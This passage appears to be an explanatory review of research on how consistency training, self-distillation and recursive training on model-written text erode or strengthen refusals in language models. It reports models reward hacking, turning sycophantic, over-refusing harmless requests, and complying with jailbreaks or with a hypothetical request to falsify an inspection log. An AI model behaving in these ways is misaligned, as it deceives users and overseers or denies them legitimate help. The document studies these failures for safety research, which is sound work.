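They suggest that the reward strengthened instruction-following in general, including on harmful requests. This is plausible, but it isn't clear what the reward favoured. Two useful answers to an open-ended instruction seldom end with the same token, so whether an answer fell in the winning group may have depended little on how well it followed the instruction.

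Whatever the mechanism, these refusals became rarer even though the models never voted on a harmful request. A developer who checked every vote in the training data for outvoted refusals would have found none.

Mixing in jailbreaks also made training less effective at improving mathematics accuracy. Khattar and colleagues extended these runs to 350 steps so that the models would train on as many AMC problems as before. In all 15 combinations, final accuracy was 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after training on mathematics alone. Both Qwen models still improved on their starting accuracy, but the three Llama models finished below theirs in eight of nine combinations. Llama 3 8B solved none of the problems after training with the prompts aimed at it.

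In the training logs, models reused stock phrases across unrelated problems. Llama 3.2 1B often called a problem "classic" and gave the answer 0. This resembles the longer mathematics run in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, where the model ended up answering 1 to everything. Some of the Llama models' apparent gain in safety may therefore reflect a wider loss of ability to respond to the prompt.

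### Seven kinds of consistency training on flawed models

Consistency training, like majority voting, rewards agreement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards it as a possible way to align models on tasks where correct answers are hard to check, but warns that some methods could lead to misalignment. Two AISI researchers, Africa and Mani (2026), tested this risk in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They gave models known faults and measured whether consistency training made the faults more or less common.

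They made 108 deliberately flawed models. For each of four faults, they trained five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters with five random seeds each, and two 70-billion-parameter models once. The faults were:

- Reward hacking: the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment: after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
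- Sycophancy: the model agrees with a user's wrong answer to a sum.
- Spurious correlation: the model relies on an irrelevant clue, such as a restaurant review's mention of ambiance, to judge whether the review is positive.

The sycophancy training used only about 20 examples, all of which showed the model confirming a user's correct answer. Many of the resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. Before consistency training, the average fault rate was 77.6% for sycophancy, 76.1% for reward hacking, 40.3% for spurious correlation and 18.0% for emergent misalignment.

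Five of the seven consistency methods produce pseudo-labels, on which the flawed model then trains:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different procedures, and a separate ranking model chooses one.
- Multi-view consistency asks for an answer in three formats and keeps the plain version if it agrees with at least one other.
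- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5, then trains it on the answer with the score in front.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one "clean" and one with an addition that might change the answer, such as the user's own opinion. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines it, the original model answers the clean prompt and the new model learns to give that answer to the altered one. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts more alike.

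None of the seven is a plain majority vote, so the study is evidence about pressure towards consistency in general, and only indirectly about voting.

### Faults that fell and faults that rose

Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment became less frequent in 71.9% of runs and reward hacking in 63.4%. Sycophancy became less frequent in only 24.7%, and spurious correlation in 49.7%, about the rate expected by chance. These figures come from the paper's table of totals for each fault, which includes the 70-billion-parameter models. The paper's text gives a total of 602 runs, but the table's rows add up to 682. The text also gives 80 runs for BCT and ACT together, while the paper's capability table lists 80 for each, which is the same difference of 80.

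The next table shows results by method for the smaller models only. Each cell gives the average change in percentage points, then the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent. The first six rows come from the paper's comparison with a control, explained below, and the last two come from its table of BCT and ACT results.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
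|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | −0.7 (30%) |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +4.2 (12%) |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Multi-view | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +4.2 (20%) |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +7.8 (24%) |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | +6.0 (24%) |
| BCT | −48.5 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) | +10.0 (35%) |
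| ACT | −55.2 (100%) | −17.2 (95%) | +18.8 (10%) |

The paper's table of significance tests gives 74% instead of 80% for diverse decoding and self-refinement on reward hacking, because it adds two runs with the largest models to the 25 with smaller ones. Reward hacking did not fall in either of the added runs.

BCT and ACT may have achieved their very large reductions in reward hacking partly by damaging the models' ability to do anything complicated. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score about 25%, models trained with BCT averaged 25.7% and those trained with ACT averaged 28.2%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged 52% to 53%.

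The evidence on sycophancy also looks weaker than it first appears. Sycophancy did not fall in 75% of runs, but that figure includes any runs with no change, so it does not show that sycophancy rose in all of them. Models that already agreed with nearly every wrong answer had little room to get worse.

Much of the average rise also comes from one model. With the five methods that produce pseudo-labels, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average rise over all five smaller models was only about four points, so the other three must have averaged a rise of less than half a point. These methods can amplify sycophancy, but how much depends heavily on the starting model.

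Scale may also matter. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs with the 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. These results are exploratory because each combination of model and method had only one seed.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one sample or wording to another and strengthens those that stay the same. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. To measure this variation, they compared the pseudo-labels that two sizes of Llama produced for the same prompts, and found about ten times as much divergence for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because they compared two models rather than one model's answers under different conditions.

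The proposal fits Khattar and colleagues' explanation of why refusals can win, because in both, uniform behaviour has an advantage whether it is good or bad. A principled refusal that depends on the details of a case may therefore be more vulnerable than a stock refusal, although neither study tested this.

### The selection proposition and the control

Africa and Mani also proved when choosing among samples should make a fault more common. Suppose a method draws k independent answers to a prompt, gives each a score, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Let

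η(s) = the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault.

If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a random one, and this probability never falls as k grows. If η never rises with the score, the reverse holds. The proof uses the fact that the highest of several scores tends to exceed a single random score and to increase with the number of samples.

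As an invented example, suppose half of a model's answers to the engineer score high and half score low. The model falsifies the log in 80% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones, so a random answer has a 60% chance of falsifying it. The best of three answers is low-scoring only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. Its chance of falsifying the log is therefore 7/8 × 80% + 1/8 × 40% = 75%. If the rate were 60% in both groups, it would stay at 60% however many answers the method sampled.

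The proposition does not strictly cover majority voting, because an answer's vote count depends on the other samples. Developers can still use it before training, by scoring a set of answers and checking whether the high-scoring ones show the fault more often.

In the experiments, η usually varied by less than ten percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection should have had little effect, yet some faults changed a great deal. Africa and Mani also varied k from 1 to 16 for reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. Self-rewarding reduced the fault by 22.0% with a single answer and by 7.3% with 16. Self-confidence reduced it by 17.1% with a single answer, 19.5% with four and 9.8% with 16. These seem to be relative changes, because the reported reduction in a related test was 39.0%, from a starting rate of 22.78%.

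That related test replaced some of the pseudo-labels with another model's answers. When half came from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. When half came from a stronger 70-billion-parameter one, it shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. Some of this is noise, since the two starting figures differ although both come from runs with no replacement labels, but the source of the answers seems to have mattered more than their quality.

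In a simpler control, the model generated one answer to each prompt by greedy decoding and trained on it, with no scoring, filtering or choice among samples. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, much as with several of the consistency methods. Sycophancy did not rise on average. Africa and Mani conclude that training on self-generated text explains much of the reduction in the more variable faults, because the pseudo-labels have a different distribution from the model's usual output. They suggest that selection and refinement contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

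The conclusion about sycophancy is tentative because, in paired comparisons, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did. The control removes the choice among complete answers, but it uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so still favours the most common behaviour. If a model's first token decides whether it declines to falsify the log, and declining has a 30% chance, the control would never train on a refusal. A cleaner control would train on every sampled answer, so that on average each behaviour kept its original frequency.

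Sycophancy also persisted when a separately trained reward model chose the best answer. It fell in only two of 20 runs, and its average rose by 1.5 points. Reward hacking fell in 13 of the 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 15.

Training that reduced one fault could also weaken refusals. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how far a model complies with forbidden requests, the average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Lower scores are safer, as stated in the caption to the paper's graph of these results, but an appendix describes the rise as an improvement in safety.

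The final score is still low on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT gives little credit to vague or incoherent help, so a flawed model can score low without refusing, which may explain the near-zero starting score. Some of the increase might come from more coherent answers. But the rise is consistent, and a developer who measured only the intended improvement, such as a fall in reward hacking, could miss a change for the worse.

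### When the starting answer is good

Consistency training can strengthen refusals when the model already refuses the plain request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained models to ignore misleading additions to a prompt. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher and sees the clean prompt x, while the student sees the altered prompt x′. The student writes an answer, and at each token yₜ the method calculates

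log student(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens) − log teacher(yₜ | x, earlier tokens).

Training reduces the average of this quantity. If the student writes something that the teacher assigns a low probability to when the prompt lacks the misleading addition, the student becomes less likely to write it again. The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from its own current answers, while BCT uses a fixed set of answers from the original model.

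For sycophancy, the altered prompt was a multiple-choice question with a statement promoting a wrong option. Across three models, the rate of choosing that option fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% after BCT. Most of the remaining wrong choices were probably ordinary mistakes, because after training the statement raised the rate by only one to three percentage points. Accuracy on questions without the statement was essentially unchanged.

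For jailbreaks, the clean prompt was a direct harmful request, which the original model normally refused, and the altered prompt hid the same request in a role-play or similar framing. Han and colleagues trained on 100 requests and tested on 100 others. The jailbreaks succeeded 32%, 38% and 36% of the time against the three models before training, and 0%, 0% and 1% of the time afterwards.

BCT was almost as effective on this fixed set, with 0%, 4% and 0%, but it badly damaged gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model then refused many more harmless requests and scored below 10% on each of three general benchmarks. The on-policy version preserved much more of the model's ability.

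Another experiment taught models to raise safety concerns without a reminder. The teacher's prompt included a relevant safety fact that the student's prompt lacked. In one example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. After on-policy training, a small Qwen model declined and explained the choking risk. Training made this principled refusal more likely, even though the teacher's instructions were to give the safety information without refusing to engage.

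The test questions covered different areas of safety from the training questions, so the models had learned more than a list of facts. One of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, also became somewhat too cautious, and its score on harmless questions in the same areas fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

Africa and Mani say their sycophancy results differ from such successes because earlier work started with models that usually gave good answers to clean prompts. Their own models were often sycophantic already, so the target answers contained the fault. Han and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, saying that their method needs a prompt to which the teacher reliably responds well and that it adds no new knowledge.

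A developer therefore has to choose the clean prompt carefully. Suppose the model declines when the engineer asks directly for a false entry, but complies when the engineer adds that a manager has approved it. Training the model to ignore the manager's approval would protect the refusal. Now suppose the model logs a passing entry when asked, but declines when the engineer mentions that nobody carried out the test. If the developer treated that detail as irrelevant, the same method would teach the model to ignore the fact that justifies refusing.

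Consistency training can also fix problems left by another method. Inoculation prompting changes the prompts used in training so that a model picks up less of an unwanted trait, but the trait can return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, found that BCT reduced this effect. BCT would weaken any trait that appears only in certain situations if the clean prompt did not bring it out, whether the trait is harmful or a scruple.

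### The missing test of a minority refusal

No published experiment appears to test directly what voting does to a principled refusal held by a minority. Khattar and colleagues did not report whether refusals were in the minority on individual prompts, or what reasons the models gave. Africa and Mani studied faults, so the minority answer in their experiments was often the good one, but they did not track refusals that came with a stated reason. Han and colleagues started with refusals that were already common.

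A direct test would need requests that a model declines, for a clear reason, in, say, 20% to 40% of its answers. The experimenter would train one copy of the model on the answers that win a vote and another on all the answers, then count each copy's refusals and the reasons it gives on new requests.

The closest evidence comes from groups of models that discuss a question, without any training. In one case from *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), a model acting as a radiologist correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, while two others, acting as a cardiologist and an internist, called them normal. The coordinating model acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but still chose the majority answer. Training a successor only on the group's final answers would leave out the radiologist's correct one.

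A discussion that ends in agreement can hide a minority view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models that abandoned a correct answer for the majority's wrong one. Their internal activations often still contained the intermediate fact that led to the correct answer, although this doesn't show that the models believed it. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the majority's answer on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when it could not.

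## Experiments on refusals under repeated self-distillation

Repeated self-distillation can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, even if it refused nearly all of them at first. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained two models on their own answers to 20 harmful requests. At first, the models refused these requests or answered them safely. After a few passes through the same requests, they complied with almost all the harmful requests in a separate test.

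### The training loop

The teacher's extra context was a short cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", which the student did not see. One version of the loop works like this:

1. Give the current model a harmful request together with the cue, and record its answer.
2. Adjust the model slightly so that it becomes more likely to give that answer without the cue.
3. Go on to the next request, using the adjusted model as both teacher and student.
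4. After the twentieth request, start again from the first.

This version is "off-policy" because the student learns from answers that the model gave with the cue. In the on-policy version, the model answers without the cue, and the cue then appears after the answer, like a user's comment. As in Han and colleagues' on-policy training, training makes a token rarer if the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does.

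The two models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, refused in different ways. Eighteen of Qwen3's 20 recorded first answers began with almost the same apology. Phi-4 more often redirected the request to something safe, such as how to protect an account when asked about hacking one. Adding either cue to a prompt left the original models' compliance about the same or lowered it.

### How much compliance rose

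The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with a classifier that labels each answer as refusal or compliance. Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. With "I like Owls", Phi-4 reached 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", depending on the model, and to 73% with "I like Owls" in Qwen3.

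A third cue, "Do not help with my request", left compliance about the same or lowered it, so repetition alone doesn't explain the rise. The trained models did as well as before on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions, so a developer who tested only general ability would have missed the change.

These figures are peaks, because the researchers tested each run at the point where compliance on a validation set was highest, leaving out models that gave incoherent answers more than 5% of the time. For off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance peaked after four passes in Phi-4 and six in Qwen3. The researchers used the same rule for the cue to refuse, so the absence of a rise there is more convincing. The variation between training runs is less clear, because several captions describe the three random seeds as repeated sampling of answers.

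In a more realistic experiment with Qwen3, another model played a friendly user. In the on-policy version, the user praised whatever Qwen3 wrote, including its refusals, and compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In the off-policy version, the user asked beforehand for clear explanations and said that refusals were welcome, and compliance reached as much as 64%.

This feedback was not entirely neutral, because a preference for clear explanations slightly favours explaining over declining. The user who praised refusals would also praise a harmful answer, so the feedback did nothing to correct the model once it began to comply.

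Mixing in random harmless prompts gave little protection. When they made up 15 of the 20 training prompts, compliance with harmful requests still reached 72% in Qwen3 and 90% in Phi-4 under off-policy self-distillation, although it fell to 14% in Qwen3 under the on-policy version. Self-distillation on selected harmless prompts alone can also make a model more compliant with harmful requests.

The effect was larger in larger models. Across six sizes of Qwen3, compliance fell in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to context, so self-distillation has more effect on them. Smaller models also complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise. Compliance in the 14-billion-parameter model rose by 66 points to 97%, so SORRY-Bench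 can't show whether the effect keeps growing beyond that size.

### How a small bias compounds

The researchers hypothesize that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first words, and that each round of training builds on the last. If an answer opens with something other than an apology, the model is more likely to comply. They compared the original Qwen3 with the trained one and found that the two diverged more with each round, mostly in the first few tokens. This fits earlier work suggesting that safety training mainly affects the start of an answer.

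However, the measurement is weak evidence for the cause. Refusals and compliant answers usually begin differently, so almost any process that turned one into the other would change the opening words.

A simple calculation shows how compounding could work. Suppose the cue multiplies the odds of complying by a constant c, and the student learns to match the teacher exactly. If the teacher is always the latest model, then after n updates

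odds of complying = starting odds × cⁿ.

Suppose a model declines to falsify the inspection log 95% of the time, so its odds of complying are 1 to 19. Let c be 1.05, a 5% increase in the odds. Six passes through 20 requests make 120 updates.

| Updates | Chance of complying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 30 | 19% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 90 | 81% |
| 120 | 95% |

The first update changes the model's behaviour by about 0.2 percentage points, which a developer would be very unlikely to notice. But together, the 120 updates turn a model that nearly always declines into one that nearly always complies.

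In a vote among 15 answers from the original model, this refusal would lose about twice in ten million votes. Under unbiased copying, where a behaviour can be lost only by chance, its expected frequency would stay at 95%. A majority therefore protects a behaviour from being outvoted, but not from a procedure that makes it slightly less likely in every round. Refusal was the dominant behaviour on the 20 training requests, so its loss in these experiments was not a case of a minority behaviour being outvoted.

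The calculation also predicts that if the teacher never changes, the student's chance of complying will stop rising at 5.2%, because the student can only match the original model's behaviour with the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by freezing the teacher, and compliance did not rise. When they instead fine-tuned the models directly on the first set of safe answers, compliance fell slightly. Both results suggest that repeatedly updating the teacher is essential to the rise in compliance.

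The cues did not make the original models more compliant, which doesn't fit a constant c. It means c was apparently no higher than one at the start, and a constant below one would have strengthened refusal. The true value may have been slightly above one, but by too little for the test to detect. Or the cues may at first have changed only the wording of refusals, and begun to favour compliance after the model had changed. No experiment has yet distinguished these explanations.

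### Learning from real users and self-made tasks

The simulated users were based on a method for learning from ordinary conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses a person's next message as the teacher's context. As with demonstrations, training reinforces an answer if the added context makes it more probable. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probabilities with and without that context. The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, this signal equals the user's hidden reward for the answer minus a normalising term, so training favours what the user wants. If the engineer replies to a refusal with "I only asked you to fill in the form", the model may learn to decline less often. The researchers warn of this risk, saying that the method can't tell benign signals from adversarial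 ones.

They also found that unrelated messages produce a signal close to zero, and concluded that the method is robust to them. Yet "I like Owls" is unrelated to the harmful requests and had a large effect, possibly because even a signal close to zero can add up when the same cue pushes in the same direction hundreds of times. Real messages vary, so their side effects may partly cancel out.

In their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on about 50,000 exchanges from real conversations, which improved most of its scores on general helpfulness and instruction-following. The answers in those conversations came from older models, so the model being trained did not keep generating its own training text. The main benchmarks did not test refusals, so the improvements don't show that refusals survived.

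Other forms of self-training can reduce refusals without any cue. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model writes coding tasks and then solves them. The share of safe answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. They also asked two of the models for risky code, and the refusal rates fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%.

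In two further runs, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Practice at completing coding tasks may have favoured doing what a prompt asks. Khattar and colleagues similarly found that refusals weakened after voting on ordinary instructions. These runs differ from cases where a dominant refusal was lost, because the two models already refused less than a third of the time on average.

Context that looks harmless can also sharply reduce refusals without any training. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, notes from its own earlier software tasks. Its refusal rate for risky code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% without any change to its parameters. The prompt also encouraged the model to use the notes to complete the task, which may explain part of the fall. If a developer used the same notes as context for self-distillation, the student would probably learn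 to refuse less often even when the notes were absent.

### One round of training on model-written answers

Ordinary fine-tuning on model-written answers can weaken safeguards in a single round. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained two Llama 3.1 models on about 13,500 general questions, with answers written by people, by the model itself, or by a group of four models of similar size that included it. They then tested the models on harmful requests, both plain and with jailbreak wording. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as seriously harmful.

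| Model | Source of training answers | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None (before training) | 1% | 38% |
| 8B | Itself | 4% | 66% |
| 8B | Four models | 2% | 59% |
| 8B | People | 47% | 54% |
| 70B | None (before training) | 5% | 14% |
| 70B | Itself | 6% | 22% |
| 70B | Four models | 5% | 29% |
| 70B | People | 24% | 48% |

Training on model-written answers had little effect on responses to plain requests, while training on human answers did much more damage. But the jailbreak results show that the 8B model's safeguards had become considerably weaker after training on model-written answers. A developer who tested only plain requests might therefore wrongly conclude that a model's own answers are safe to train on.

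Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that training on human-written answers disturbs a model's earlier safety training more than training on model-written text does, because human answers differ more from the model's usual output. The harmful answers from models trained on human text were often of poor quality, whereas models trained on model-written text stayed fluent and could therefore be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

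Using several source models did not reliably reduce harmful answers to jailbreaks. When small models wrote the answers used to train the 70B model, its rate of harmful answers was 40% with four sources and 64% with one. When large models wrote them, the rate was 51% with four sources and 30% with one. The suggested explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that several large models give conflicting examples of how to handle safety. The judge was the original 70B model, so it may share some of the tested models' blind spots.

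### When self-generated answers strengthen refusals

Training a model on its own answers can also make it refuse more reliably. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen copy of a model harmful requests, with an instruction saying that the requests were harmful and that the model should refuse. They removed unsafe answers with a separate safety classifier and trained the model on the rest, without the instruction. The training data also included the model's normal answers to harmless prompts.

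In Qwen3 8B, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 35% to 9%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%, and the average reasoning score improved slightly. The same classifier filtered the training answers and scored the results, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

*ThinkSafe* differs from the harmful loop in that its context favours refusing and its teacher never changes. Either difference alone may be enough to prevent the rise in compliance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found no rise when the teacher changed but the cue asked for a refusal, or when the cue was "Excellent" but the teacher stayed fixed.

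Filtering without the instruction to refuse did not work. Lee and colleagues sampled five normal answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3 8B's average rate of unsafe answers and needless refusals rose from 19.6% to 21.3% after training on this data.

The filter mostly kept prompts that the model already handled well. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the prompt stays in the data with probability p⁵, which is 77% when p is 95% and 0.2% when p is 30%. The filter keeps every unsafe majority answer out of the training data, but it also discards nearly all the prompts that the model refuses in only a minority of samples.

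Asking the model to refuse only partly solves this problem. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used a similar method to teach Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. When instructed to refuse and given one attempt, the model produced no usable refusal for 19.9% of the prompts. Dropping those prompts would remove many of the cases where the model most needs examples. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.2%.

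Training on the resulting refusals raised the refusal rate for political manipulation from 9% to 85%, so self-generated data can make a rare refusal common. But the model also learned to refuse far too broadly, refusing 74% of the safe prompts in another test, up from 2%.

López-Ávila and colleagues reduced this problem by adding pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 92% to 88%. For the chemical plant, the harmful prompt might be a request to record a pass for a test that nobody carried out, and the harmless one a request to record a pass for a test that a technician had completed.

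## Experiments with successive generations and groups of models

In repeated self-distillation, one model learns from its own output. Other experiments train a chain of models, each on text written by the one before, or a group of models that learn from one another's output. Most of these experiments measure text or knowledge, such as how well a model predicts real writing, which grammatical forms it uses or how many problems it solves. None of them counted refusals, but two came closer to measuring dispositions. One tracked the political lean of generated tweets, and the other how much work agents in a simulated market put into an arithmetic problem before answering.

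### An early chain of language models

Shumailov and colleagues, who coined the term "model collapse", ran their language experiment on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They ran the whole process five times with different random seeds.

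Their measure was perplexity, which is

exp(−average log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token).

Fine-tuning on the real articles cut OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. A model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 34 equally probable tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher in later generations that trained only on artificial text, but they still predicted the articles far better than the original model did before fine-tuning.

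When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor. That version of the experiment made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain all of the difference. But the result fits what Gerstgrasser and colleagues found when they kept the original data in the training pool.

The evidence on rare cases is indirect. Shumailov and colleagues used the original model to score text written by later ones, and found that it assigned high probability to a growing share of that text, as would be expected if unusual sentences were disappearing. The later models also wrote some text that the original model would almost never have produced, so new errors appeared while the original variety shrank. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model trained on artificial text placed a St Peter's Basilica in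 Buenos Aires.

Both chance and the way the models generated text caused these losses. The models used beam search, which kept only the five most probable continuations at each step and so avoided unusual text from the start. The paper's mathematics describes random drift, but the language experiment also involved selection for common text.

### Which forms disappear first

If drift is occurring, rare forms should disappear before common ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* on two larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, so only the text carried anything over to the next generation.

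One experiment tracked 50 sentence constructions, grouped by how common they were at the start. After ten generations of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy, a measure of variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rare irregular verbs also changed before common ones. The models had replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by the third generation but did not replace "went" until the tenth.

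The original model had learned the word "wrung", and every generation started again from that model. Training on text that rarely contained the word was enough to override what the model had learned. Starting each successor from the same well-behaved model may therefore not preserve a refusal that is missing from the new training data.

Frequency accounted for about half of the variation in how long constructions lasted (the correlation was 0.73). Constructions that depend on the conversation around them, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Many context-dependent constructions are also rare, so it is hard to separate the effect of context from that of frequency.

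Guo and colleagues also tried filtering the passages. In one version, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether it could be summarised faithfully. The researchers kept the 70% with the highest scores. Irregular verb forms then declined by 15.3% over ten generations, compared with 42.7% without a filter.

The researchers measured how regularly similar meanings took similar grammatical forms, on a scale where the seed text scored 0.41. After ten generations the score was 0.31 with no filter, 0.33 when a random 70% was kept, and 0.48 with the quality filter. This supports Riis's point that selecting for quality can preserve structure, but the outcome depends on the filter's criterion. A refusal to write a log entry gives a reader little information to recover, so this filter might well discard it.

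Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, disputes that rarity is the main reason why forms disappear. Liu followed 17 features of language through eleven generations of five older models, from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion. Some features of GPT-2's text became much more common while others nearly vanished:

| Feature | Change in frequency |
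|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" | +126% |
| Regular past tense | +80% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Irregular past tense | −52% |
| Subjunctive | −53% |
| Passive voice | −56% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

Liu's explanation is structural depth, the number of nested grammatical dependencies that a feature needs. The word "however" needs none, a passive needs two and a subjunctive three. If a model makes each necessary choice correctly with probability p, it completes a structure of depth d with probability pᵈ, so it completes deeper structures less often, and they become rarer in the next training set. Across the five models, the rank correlation between depth and the rate of loss was 0.54, compared with 0.23 for frequency. Fine-tuning on human text produced no such pattern.

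The broad pattern, in which shallow features generally gained on deep ones, is more convincing than the details. Depth accounts for only about 29% of the variation in ranks, and exclamation marks, which need no structure, fell most steeply. Results also differed between models. In a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, question marks rose by 44%, the irregular past tense by 18% and parentheses by 723%. In the largest model, the deeper features hardly changed on average while the shallow ones multiplied. The collapse of deep structures is therefore mainly a finding about GPT-2.

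The changes in GPT-2 are too large to be due to chance. Each generation produced about 768,000 tokens, and the first included nearly 800 exclamation marks, or roughly one per thousand tokens. In the bag model, sampling noise would typically change such a count by about 4% in one generation and 11% over ten. Exclamation marks fell by 99%, so something in the procedure must have favoured other text. The sampling settings are one possible cause, because they excluded improbable tokens and penalised repetition, although Liu found the same relation with depth under other settings.

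A developer who tracked only summary statistics would have missed the loss and concluded that GPT-2's text was getting richer. The variety of its vocabulary rose by 10%, and its sentences became 45% deeper on a standard measure of grammatical complexity because the model chained clauses together.

The speed of loss also depends on the model. *Break Step* (2026) compares chains of small models. In these, SmolLM2-1.7B lost vocabulary variety more slowly than seven others, and two StableLM models were among the fastest to lose it. This ranking may not hold under ordinary sampling, because the chains reused the same random seed, whereas the theory of drift assumes new randomness in every generation.

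### How the human data change the outcome

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, asked whether the human text in a chain affects how the chain develops. They used tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each chain ran for 20 generations, and every generation added its own posts and some newly sampled human ones to a growing pool of text.

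In one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly fell when models wrote a sixteenth of the additions. They fell more when models wrote an eighth or a quarter, but raising the share above a half did little further damage.

The researchers then ran 1,600 chains on 800 small sets of similar texts to see which properties of the human data predicted the losses. Chains that started from a more varied vocabulary lost more quality and variety, while chains that started from better-written text lost less of both. A wider range of meanings was associated with a smaller loss of quality but, across all sets, had no clear link to the loss of variety. These are correlations, so deliberately changing one property might not have the same effect.

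The losses were also mostly separate for each kind of text. When the models trained on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, only three of the 21 statistically significant effects linked one source to another. If refusals worked the same way, adding good text on other subjects would do little to protect them. But Khattar and colleagues found that refusals weakened after a vote on ordinary instructions, so other text may affect a disposition such as refusal more than it affects the style of a tweet.

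The experiment that came closest to testing a disposition used tweets by United States senators. Kovač and colleagues made five training sets, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and had another model rate the political lean of the tweets each chain of models produced. Over the generations, strongly left-wing and right-wing tweets became rarer and neutral ones became more common, while the shares of moderately left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same.

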